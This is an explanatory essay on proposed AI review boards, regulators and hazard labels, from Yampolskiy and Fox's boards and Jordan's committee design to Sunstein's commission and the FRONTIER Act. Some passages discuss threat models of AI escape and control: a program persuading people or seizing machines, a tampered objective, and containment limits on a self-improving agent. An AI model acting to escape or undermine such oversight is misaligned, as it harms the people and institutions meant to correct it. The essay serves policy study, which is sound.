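# Oversight Committees and Hazard Labels for Dangerous AI: The Proposals and Whether They Could Work

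## What has been proposed and the ideas behind it

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed two ways of handling dangerous technology from older fields. The first is the oversight body, a standing group, public or private, with a mandate to examine AI systems or AI research for danger. Ethics boards in medical research are a precedent. The second is the danger label, which is any standard mark, grade or text on a product that shows how dangerous it is, like the radiation and biohazard signs in laboratories.

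Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, contributed to both proposals. In early 2012, the Live Science article *Humanity Must 'Jail' Dangerous AI to Avoid Doom, Expert Says* included his suggestion for a sign to mark a dangerous AI, a version of the biohazard or radiation symbol that uses the "@" character. The article mentioned the sign only in one picture caption and was mainly about Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity*, a paper on keeping a dangerous AI system isolated.

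The following year, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Singularity Institute (an early centre of work on AI risk), called for review boards in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Work would need a board's approval before it could go ahead. They wanted experts to identify and restrict research that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Ethics boards in medicine protect the people who take part in an experiment, but these boards were meant to protect everybody, because Yampolskiy and Fox thought that AGI without careful safety design could end in human extinction.

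Outside oversight of AI became an active political issue in the United States in 2026. In May, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) attacked a plan that the Trump administration was reportedly considering, under which the government would review and approve new models. On 2 June, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a blueprint for federal rules, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation of American stockbrokers. A self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for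 frontier AI*, Hassabis wants this body to vet frontier models, the most capable at the time, before release, and to slow the industry if needed.

### Hazard, risk and the AI hazard

Safety specialists distinguish between hazard and risk, although in conversation people use both words, and "danger", almost interchangeably. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains the distinction in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger is a hazard wherever it is, because it can maul a person. It poses more risk in the wild than in a zoo enclosure only because someone is more likely to come within its reach.

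*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

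The guide's definition of risk leaves open how to combine likelihood and severity. The simplest rule is to multiply them. By that rule, a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people equals a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills 100, since both average ten deaths a year. A board could reasonably treat the two cases very differently. *Hazard vs. Risk*, written for the general public by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), shortens the definition of risk to the likelihood that a hazard causes harm. In its example, a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with it is a risk. The shorter definition is adequate for that example, but for AI it would leave out severity, which Yampolskiy and Fox's case for review boards relies on most.

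ISO and IEC also advise against using the word "safe", because the public tends to take it to mean protected from every hazard. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends partly on society's current values. An oversight body that clears a model is therefore making a value judgement as well as measuring risk.

Writers on AI have adopted this vocabulary, though it doesn't fit easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risk assessment as trying to understand how severe and how likely potential harms are, and observes that the deployment of systems costing billions of dollars can depend on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the standard definition of a hazard to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and runs into a difficulty. Engineers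 agree that goal misspecification, giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers want, is a hazard. But it is unclear whether it is a hazard in every system, which would lead a reviewer to flag nearly everything, or only in a superintelligent system that schemes against its makers.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an artificial intelligence hazard as a computer-related risk that comes mainly from the program's "cognitive sophistication" and not from the actuators it starts with, such as motors, arms or weapons. (In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the hazard would be the cognitive ability itself.) He contrasts this with a robot hazard, such as an autonomous vehicle that carries explosive missiles and can launch them on its own initiative. Removing the missiles would eliminate most of that danger, but removing a sufficiently clever program's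 machinery would be less effective because the program might persuade people to act for it or gain control of machines elsewhere. Bostrom adds that an AI would have to be very advanced before its own ingenuity posed any significant threat.

In the zoo example, hazard and exposure are separate, because the keeper looks after the fence and the tiger cannot talk the keeper into opening it. Most safety practice relies on this separation. With an AI hazard in Bostrom's sense, the ability that makes the system dangerous also affects how long people can stay out of its reach, so an inspector would learn little from a list of the connected equipment. Yampolskiy makes a related point in the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*, that a hammer can build a house or kill someone but takes no part in the decision, while advanced AI can make its own decisions.

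Much of the current concern is about people using capable models to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, records that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In such cases a human intends and carries out the harm, but the danger still comes from what the model can work out and explain, so most of Bostrom's definition applies.

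Engineers sometimes use "hazard" in a different sense. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, define AI hazards as the root causes of a system's failure to do what its makers intend. For instance, biased training data can make a self-driving car worse at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians. These hazards generally shrink as a system gets better at its task, while the hazard Bostrom describes grows.

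### The stages of a model's life

Developers build a model in stages, and an oversight body or a label could come in at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders could examine or mark |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists propose and try out methods | Proposals, before a dangerous system exists |
| Training | Developers run data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, then refine it | Plans, data and use of computing power |
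| Evaluation | Testers check in a structured way what the model can do or tends to do | Test results and the model itself |
| Internal use | The company's staff put the model to work | Usage records and safeguards |
| Public release | Customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface | The product, its safeguards and reports of incidents |
| Downloading of weights | Anyone can copy the model and change it | The download page and the files |

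A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Reviewers can change a system most at the research stage, when they know least about it because nobody has built it yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them, users can remove safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies. Schnitzer and colleagues want developers to catch each hazard at the earliest possible stage, though some hazards, such as drift in the data the system receives, arise only in operation.

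The boundaries between stages are less clear than a table suggests. Developers typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until the results satisfy them, so evaluation is partly a step in training. Internal use is easy to overlook. The public and policymakers know little about how companies use their own most advanced systems, and a body that reviewed models only just before public release would miss what happened during internal use. After release, developers update the model and add "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, use tools and act on the world. A product may become much more capable while the model inside it stays the same, so a label would have to specify whether it covers the model or the product.

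Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, starts from Bostrom's definition and classifies the ways a system can become dangerous. He sorts them by timing, before or after deployment, and by cause, which can be intent, a mistake, the environment, or changes the system makes to itself. That gives eight combinations, four of which begin after deployment. In one of his examples, a changed sign in the objective of a program meant to cure cancer makes it work to produce more cancer. A hacker could make such a change long after a board had approved the original program. If he is right about these pathways, even a thorough one-time approval is not enough.

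The boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed would act on research proposals, while Hassabis's standards body would act shortly before release, so an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Four powers

An oversight body with only advisory power can give opinions, which the developer may ignore. A body with the power to require disclosure can make the developer hand over or publish information, such as test results, safety plans or incident reports. A body with the power to inspect can send its own staff to examine the model and the records, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. A body with the power to forbid can stop an experiment, a training run or a release.

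Each power is weaker without the others. A body that can forbid but cannot inspect has to rely on evidence the developer chose. If it can inspect but not forbid, it depends on publicity or on another authority to act on its findings. AI companies' disclosures have so far been largely by choice. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such risk management as still mostly voluntary, with a few legal regimes beginning to require parts of it.

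Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind a range of measures for AGI research, from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban. Funding limits fit awkwardly among the four powers because their effect depends on who pays for the research. Losing a grant amounts to a ban for a university group that depends on grants, but a company that pays for its own training runs would hardly be affected by funding limits.

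Lyons objects to the power to forbid because he expects mandatory government vetting to do little for security while harming innovation and competition. Yampolskiy has moved in the opposite direction. By the time of the University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024), he had concluded that nobody can control artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If he is right, supervising such a project would seem to achieve little unless it stopped the project.

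### Symbol, grade and text warning

A hazard symbol is a standard picture that warns of one kind of danger, like the radiation trefoil. It is either present or absent, whereas a grade places the product on a scale. A text warning states in words what may go wrong and, usually, what to do about it. Suppose a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A symbol would mark it only as a dangerous AI. A grade of four out of five would let a buyer compare it with rival models. A text warning could name the biological danger and state who should not have access.

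Yampolskiy's "@" sign is a symbol in this strict sense, but his later work gives a reason not to rely on it alone. He wrote in 2015 that most AI systems fall somewhere in the middle of a spectrum from completely benign to completely evil. A mark that is only present or absent divides that spectrum at a single point and can't distinguish between systems on the same side.

The distinction between hazard and risk matters for grades too, because whoever designs the scale must decide which of the two it measures. A tiger would get the same hazard grade in a zoo as in a forest, but a very different risk grade. Similarly, a model has the same abilities whether it is offered behind a company's filters or as a free download, but the risks differ. Someone also has to test the model before grading it, so any serious grading scheme depends on some form of oversight.

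Safety engineers do not expect much from labels alone. ISO and IEC rank information for users last among the ways to reduce risk, after safe design and after guards and protective devices, because people may not follow it. They also say it should not replace the other two.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of review assume that competent people can recognise a dangerous system before it does harm. Doubters can point out that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, a failure the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". If the base rate (the share of reviewed cases that are dangerous) is very low, even a careful board will raise more false alarms than true ones. But waiting for better evidence leaves society exposed to dangerous systems.

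Even if an oversight board recognises a danger, whether developers change their behaviour depends on the board's powers and independence. Critics of regulation often predict capture, in which an oversight body gradually comes to serve those it oversees. Labels have a similar problem. A warning reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, and people may stop responding to a warning they see often, an effect known as habituation.

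The last dispute is over which developers the rules would cover. Yampolskiy considers an AI that someone has deliberately made malevolent the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, and its builder would be unlikely to seek a review board's approval. A national rule also leaves out developers abroad. However, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so rules for a handful of companies could cover most of the leading systems at any given time. It is less certain how long that coverage would last, because other developers can train cheaper models on the outputs of the leading ones and gain some of their abilities without coming under the same rules.

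## Review boards that approve or stop AI research

### The argument from other dangerous research

Yampolskiy and Fox argue that AI research needs review boards because societies already restrict other research that can do harm. Societies limit or ban some medical and psychological experiments to protect participants, restrict experiments on animals, and have agreed moratoriums on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because of what these could do to humanity. Yampolskiy and Fox put work towards AGI without careful safety design in the same class, because a machine that can solve any kind of problem and improve itself could outcompete people for the resources they live on. Boards can also govern research in practice. Ethics boards have overseen university studies since the 1970s and, despite criticism and weak formal powers, have managed to regulate how scientists run experiments.

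Yampolskiy and Fox also draw on genetic engineering. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists who worked with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) agreed on rules for containing it in laboratories and ruled out some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Most scientists have followed the rules since, although breaking them could have given a laboratory a competitive edge.

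Asilomar is a better precedent for AI review boards than medical ethics boards are. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that US federal policy tells medical ethics boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. A board that followed this policy would have to ignore the harm that worries Yampolskiy and Fox. The Asilomar rules did deal with danger to people outside the research. But the biologists could name the experiments they feared, so their good compliance is no evidence that a committee would recognise a danger nobody had listed.

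The proposed board would consist of AI experts trained in the ethical questions that advanced AI raises. It would review each research proposal and decide whether the project concerns narrow AI, which automates one kind of task such as sorting mail or checking spelling, or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects would go ahead. For the others, the board could choose any measure from supervision to a complete ban, though Yampolskiy and Fox give no rule for choosing among them. They want to encourage research on safety measures for AGI, as long as the research's risks are proportionate to its benefits. They also support review because an AI modelled on the human mind might be able to suffer, in which case some experiments would wrong the AI itself.

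### Doubts about the boards

Two years later, Yampolskiy returned to the idea in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). The survey discusses review boards alongside two broader proposals. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a law that would send research in dangerous areas to a federal board, which would forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate a line of research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern" about it.

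Review boards could hold back risky work while safety research catches up, a policy known as differential intellectual progress. But nobody knows for certain which work to hold back. Building AGI early, while hardware is primitive and progress slow, might be safer than waiting, or it might be more dangerous because researchers have not yet worked out which designs are safe. A board would need a view on this before it could judge hard cases.

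Sotala and Yampolskiy also report an objection from the AGI developer Ben Goertzel, who sees no clear division between narrow AI and AGI and says that attempts to define one have failed. They say in a footnote that they use the two categories for simplicity. That simplification is less of a problem in a survey than for a board whose main decision depends on the distinction.

Regulation could also fail because one country outside the rules might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Limits in one place could encourage rivals elsewhere to hurry. Researchers who consider the fears overblown may follow only the letter of the rules, and interest groups will lobby for whatever suits them. AGI research is also easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, although Sotala and Yampolskiy think that leading research usually takes investments large enough for others to notice. They favour regulation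 in general, because an arms race seems to them one of the worst possible outcomes and states have brought other technologies under international rules. But they say that the most effective approach remains unclear, even though one of them had proposed the boards.

### Jordan's committee

Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration then at Virginia Tech, complained that people calling for review boards, including Yampolskiy and Fox, had not explained how to build one. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) based a design on three kinds of committee that already operate in American research institutions.

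| Committee | Origin | Members | What Jordan borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board, for research on people | Abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study; common federal rules from 1991 | At least five, with varied backgrounds, including one from outside the institution | A short statement of principles, formal promises of compliance to the government, a public register of projects |
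| Animal care and use committee | Public anger at animal experiments; the Animal Welfare Act of 1966 | Veterinarians have an active role | Experts who work with AI systems throughout their life; later, AI reviewers |
| Institutional biosafety committee | The 1974–75 moratorium on recombinant DNA research | At least five with relevant expertise, and at least two from outside | Risk groups, containment levels, a route to federal review, attention to national security |

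An institutional review board reads a protocol, a document in which researchers explain the purpose of a study, how they will choose participants and obtain consent, and what they will do with the data. The board can exempt harmless studies and send others to its full membership, which checks that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the expected benefits justify the remaining ones. Committees that review animal research ask whether researchers could replace the animals with another method, reduce their number, or refine the procedure so that the animals suffer less.

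Biosafety committees use four risk groups for organisms and toxins, based on how likely and how severe the harm is, and six levels of review for experiments. The lowest level covers exempt activities, such as buying genetically modified rodents. The highest level covers experiments that need approval from both the local committee and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it.

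Jordan uses the biosafety committee as her main model because it is the newest of the three and handles the science with the greatest uncertainty. Altered DNA may replicate or produce unwanted traits, and she expects similar surprises from AI. She also likes the committee's fixed categories, since vague ones have led institutional review boards to make very different demands on researchers. The biosafety model also fixes the weakness in the medical analogy, because containment protects people outside the experiment.

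Her AI committee would have at least seven human members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one person from the community with no tie to the institution. As systems become more capable, one member would speak "for" the AI, much as veterinarians speak for laboratory animals. A named official would take on the institution's legal obligations. The committee would have about the same power as existing ones, so it could block any project that needed its approval. It would consider only narrow questions about harm, not research methods, the overall value of AI, or basic research whose link to AI is still hypothetical. Yampolskiy and Fox might object to that last exclusion, since they wanted boards to catch work that could later lead to AGI.

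Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups by their effect on human decision-making and welfare, and on animals. Group 1 systems, such as a game that adapts to its player, pose no threat. Group 2 systems could interfere in a limited way unless someone takes countermeasures in time, for example when a diagnostic program erodes doctors' skill. Group 3 systems interfere significantly, and developers should build countermeasures alongside them. Her example is a machine that forms emotional bonds with people, as in the film *AI*. Group 4 systems, such as a superintelligence that replicates itself beyond human control, cause irreparable harm, and countermeasures are a distant prospect. A parallel scale for autonomous machines runs from robot vacuum cleaners to fully autonomous humanoids.

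The groups then feed into levels of review:

| Review | Typical projects |
|---|---|
| None | Teaching demonstrations on isolated systems; buying a commercial AI to study it |
| Notice to the local committee | Group 1, such as taking an existing system apart in a laboratory |
| Local approval | Group 2, such as first tests without contact with people or animals |
| Local approval, approval from the human-subjects or animal committee, and federal advice | Groups 2 and 3, such as pilot studies with monitored volunteers |
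| Local review and federal advice on containment | Group 3, such as putting a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
| Full local and federal review | Groups 3 and 4; any deployment without a reliable off switch |

Group 3 appears in three rows, so the group alone does not determine the level. The scale also barely covers misuse. A chatbot that could help a novice make a pathogen does not damage anyone's decision-making, so the committee would learn of it mainly through a separate declaration on dual-use research, meaning work that others could use to cause harm. Jordan would prefer a federal committee to handle those cases.

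She places most review at the local level because a single federal commission might have too many projects to handle. A federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise, would review the dangerous ones. Her precedent is an NIH advisory committee that held public hearings on the hardest recombinant DNA projects, but it was losing that role as she wrote. In April 2019 the NIH turned it into a forum for broader discussion of new technologies. At the global level, she asks whether ISO or IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, should set the criteria or even host international committees, and leaves the question open. She also warns of known faults in existing committees, including slow bureaucracy, capture by powerful interests, too little authority to investigate, and no proper route of appeal.

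### A worked example

Suppose a university team sets up an open-weight language model as an agent on 64 chips with no internet connection and lets it edit the program that will train its successor. Each night the agent tries changes and keeps those that raise its successor's score on a set of programming tests. Each week the best successor replaces the agent. The team asks Jordan's committee for permission to continue for six months.

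On the application form, the team describes its expertise, the systems it will produce, the people who will interact with them, risks and benefits, network access, security, links to industry and publication plans. Most of this is easy to fill in, but the team can say almost nothing about the twentieth version of the agent, even though it can describe the first accurately.

The committee then checks whether the project is exempt. Buying a commercial AI to study it needs no review. A team that rented a company's model and built the same loop around it might claim this exemption, but the committee would probably refuse because the project creates new systems.

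Choosing a risk group is harder. Nobody outside the laboratory will use the agent, so its direct effect on people looks like group 1 or 2, but its possible successors look more like group 4. Group 3 is a natural compromise because it requires countermeasures against loss of control from the start. Knowing how far the agent can improve before progress levels off would settle the matter, but the team is running the experiment to find that out.

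Seven people on one campus can approve the project if it falls in group 2, but it probably goes to the federal committee if it falls in group 3. Jordan's sample projects offer little guidance on which group fits, since most of the serious ones involve deployment or contact with volunteers, and this project involves neither. The dual-use declaration may not help either. Her examples of dual use are surveillance, weapons, and devices that alter soldiers' thinking, whereas better training code would be useful to almost anyone, including someone who wanted to train a dangerous model.

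Both committees might approve the project on four conditions: the chips stay offline, the team keeps to a fixed amount of computing power, a person approves each weekly successor, and work stops if the test scores jump by more than a set amount. Changes to the plan would still be a problem. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the international code for medical research, researchers may not amend a protocol without the ethics committee's approval. This agent amends its protocol every night, and no committee could review each edit. The committees would instead have to approve limits on the agent's changes, and they would need the power to inspect the project to check that those limits hold.

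Yampolskiy and Fox's board would run into trouble sooner, because it must first decide whether the project is narrow. The agent's task is narrow, since it works on one program, but it uses a general model that can also translate a letter or explain a chemical reaction. If the board sorted projects by task, it would allow an experiment in self-improvement, and self-improvement is one of the main reasons Yampolskiy and Fox gave for restricting AGI research. If it sorted them by model, it would have to restrict almost every project that uses a language model, including spellcheckers, which were their example of harmless AI.

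A spellchecker and a general problem-solver, which would have been different programs in 2013, can now be the same model with different instructions. A board could instead sort projects by what the system can do in tests, how long it acts without supervision and what it can access, but a proposal written before training cannot include test results. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and researchers together, lists sorting AI research by risk level among the remaining challenges.

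### Review as a condition of funding

Everyone who applies to a participating grant programme at Stanford University has to go through its Ethics and Society Review, so the review does not need to sort projects in advance. It began in 2020 with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which releases grants only after the review is complete. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and then explain how the design of the research reduces them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

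After the funder has chosen proposals on merit, at least two academics read each one. One knows the general field and the other brings a different perspective, perhaps from philosophy or anthropology. They comment on the proposal and privately rate their concern from one to five. The researchers behind the more worrying projects must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding. Applicants must go through this process, but the funder makes the final decision and can still fund a project the panel recommends against.

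In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Panellists raised a risk that the applicants had missed on 26 of the small projects. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those the panel had not asked for a response would participate again only if they had to.

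The changes were mostly modest. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name something specific they had changed. One team planned a sensor to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. After some discussion, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project. Twelve of the 35 lead researchers did not answer the survey, and a few of those interviewed had applied partly because of the review, so the respondents may have been unusually sympathetic to it. The figures show that researchers will tolerate such a process and that some adjust their plans, but not whether it prevented any harm.

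By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Reviewers found a risk of bias in 80% of the institute's projects and of deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, the review dealt with a severe hazard before the researchers had built their tool. They wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic and realised that others could use the tool to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for help. The review team then began writing a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

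The European Union has tied ethics review to grants on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to that research programme filled in an ethics checklist, outside experts screened the proposals, and serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment. Some AI conferences review ethics later, when researchers submit finished papers. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Review at this stage is late to intervene because the researchers have already built whatever the paper describes.

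The Stanford grants are roughly $400,000 per proposal, too little to give a review leverage over a large AI company, so the review would need another source of authority.

### Boards inside companies

An AI company could set up its own board. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, covers the choices this involves, beginning with the board's responsibilities. The board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help to assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret the company's ethical principles, or give whistleblowers someone to turn to. Most of these roles are advisory, and the board is strictly a review board only if it can veto or delay a release. Even a board with that power could do damage if other teams relied on it and assessed risks less carefully themselves.

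A review board's legal structure affects its independence and its access to information. An internal board consists of employees, who can more easily learn what is happening inside the organization, but senior managers can dismiss them or close the board. An external board is a separate legal entity with more freedom but less access. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, is external.

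Existing boards have between five and 22 members. A larger board can take more cases and draw on more kinds of expertise, but its members find it harder to agree. Members who meet only twice a year can't follow a complicated risk assessment. Full-time members could, but they are expensive and hard to find.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a board which needs a very large majority may be unable to decide anything. If the company needs the board's consent to release a model, a deadlock prevents the release. But if the company may go ahead unless the board objects, it can release the model despite the deadlock.

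A company that breaks a contract to obey its review board will typically owe compensation, but the board cannot force it to comply. Rights under company law are stronger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a trust a special class of shares with the power to elect directors. The trust can therefore change who runs the company, though that is different from approving each model. Members of a review board without legal force can still publish their objections or resign, and mass resignation has ended one such board.

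A board also needs money and information, and the company usually controls both. Meta reduced its financial power over its board by funding the board's trust several years in advance. Information is harder to secure, because a company can withhold a document, send it late or hide the important page in a long report. Schuett and colleagues suggest comparing several sources, since managers may be too optimistic and whistleblowers too pessimistic. They expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective. They also expect few companies to accept a binding external board, because the company would lose control of important decisions.

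## A government regulator for the most capable models

The main argument for giving oversight to the state is that a company cannot close a regulator created by law, and risks fines or prosecution if it hides documents from one. An internal review board lacks these protections, because the company can close it or withhold information from it.

### Why the law

A law also applies to developers that would never volunteer. If one company delays a model for another month of tests and its rival doesn't, the first company loses customers, so even managers who want to be cautious have a reason to hurry. Requiring both companies to run the same tests removes much of that disadvantage.

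The heads of the leading companies now accept some version of this. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published detailed views within five weeks, and that all three wanted regulation of frontier models soon. Their agreement is weak evidence that regulation would work, because a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. But it weakens the argument that the industry could not operate under binding rules.

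During the same five weeks, the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers such interventions a reason to pass a statute, because the government relied on legally doubtful powers not designed for AI and gave the affected company no due process. On this view, a regulator would protect developers as well as the public, since a statute can set criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal.

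An older LawAI memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the government's existing powers. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report the results of safety tests. The same law lets the president allocate scarce materials and services, perhaps including AI chips, but no president has used that power since the Cold War. Export controls generally do not cover published software, so they are little help with open-weight models. The memo concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing chips, training and distribution would need new legislation. President Trump revoked the order behind Biden's reporting rule in January 2025, about a year after companies began reporting.

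Trump's order of June 2026 provides for voluntary federal reviews of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, had until 1 August to set up a process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that this process is classified, so outsiders will find it hard to check where the government sets the threshold.

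### Sunstein's commission

Legal scholars have proposed public bodies for AI since at least 2014, when Ryan Calo called for a federal robotics commission, a small group of experts who would mainly advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts. Two years later Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. It could not forbid any system, but it would have influenced developers through liability. Companies that sold uncertified systems would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been negligent, while the makers of certified systems would pay only for negligence. Proposals have multiplied since, and the literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists licensing schemes and new national and international institutions among them.

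The most prominent recent proposal for an AI regulator is *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues that the United States needs a commission for AI, just as it has one for nuclear power and an agency for the environment. He would give it five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head.

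Within 90 days of its creation, the commission might have to report on the risks of AI, perhaps in a classified and a public version. It would be unlikely to have a full staff by then, so its first report would probably rely on what companies and other agencies already knew. After that, it could investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, make rules, and impose fines that companies could challenge in court. It might generally have to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. In some cases, it might also have to consult the secretaries of defense and state.

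Sunstein is sure that the commission should be able to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, but unsure whether it should license AI. Licensing would let the commission act as a review board for new models, whereas without it developers could release what they liked until the commission found an emergency. Sunstein also leaves open whether AI companies should fund the commission, as industry would fund the standards body that Hassabis wants.

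Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could still legally create one. In a traditional independent agency, the president appoints the members but can dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. According to Sunstein, the Court has recently thrown the idea onto the "constitutional garbage heap", with an exception for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few other bodies.

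As a fallback, the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it might embarrass the president. Having five members would also help a little, because a president who wanted a different decision might have to dismiss several people instead of one.

Independence matters because the regulator would review a handful of companies, and any president is likely to have friends and enemies among them. A commissioner who can be fired over a single decision may go easy on a favoured company or be harsh on one that has quarrelled with the White House. Sunstein acknowledges counterarguments but doesn't spell them out. An obvious one is that elected politicians, whom voters can remove, should decide whether to stop a technology of such military and economic importance.

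### What the schemes provide

Laws and bills so far differ in how many of the four powers they give public authorities: to advise, require disclosure, inspect and forbid. None requires official approval before every release.

| Scheme | Status | Powers | What triggers review | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Proposal | Disclosure, inspection, emergency bans; licensing undecided | Not specified | The commission, in an emergency |
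| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the US House | Disclosure, inspection by licensed private bodies, emergency bans | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; size of the company for stricter duties | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; revenue for stricter duties | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Disclosure, inspection, restriction or withdrawal | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The European Commission |
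| Statement by 21 countries and the EU | Political appeal | None yet | Every launch of a frontier model | Left open |
| Manchester Compact | British plan for 2027 | None yet | Not settled | Not settled |

The "operations" in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model. Regulators use the number of operations because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

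### The FRONTIER Act

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. It grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, which they had released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of that draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

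The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours |
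| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report every three months on risks from internal use; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

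The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model might contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

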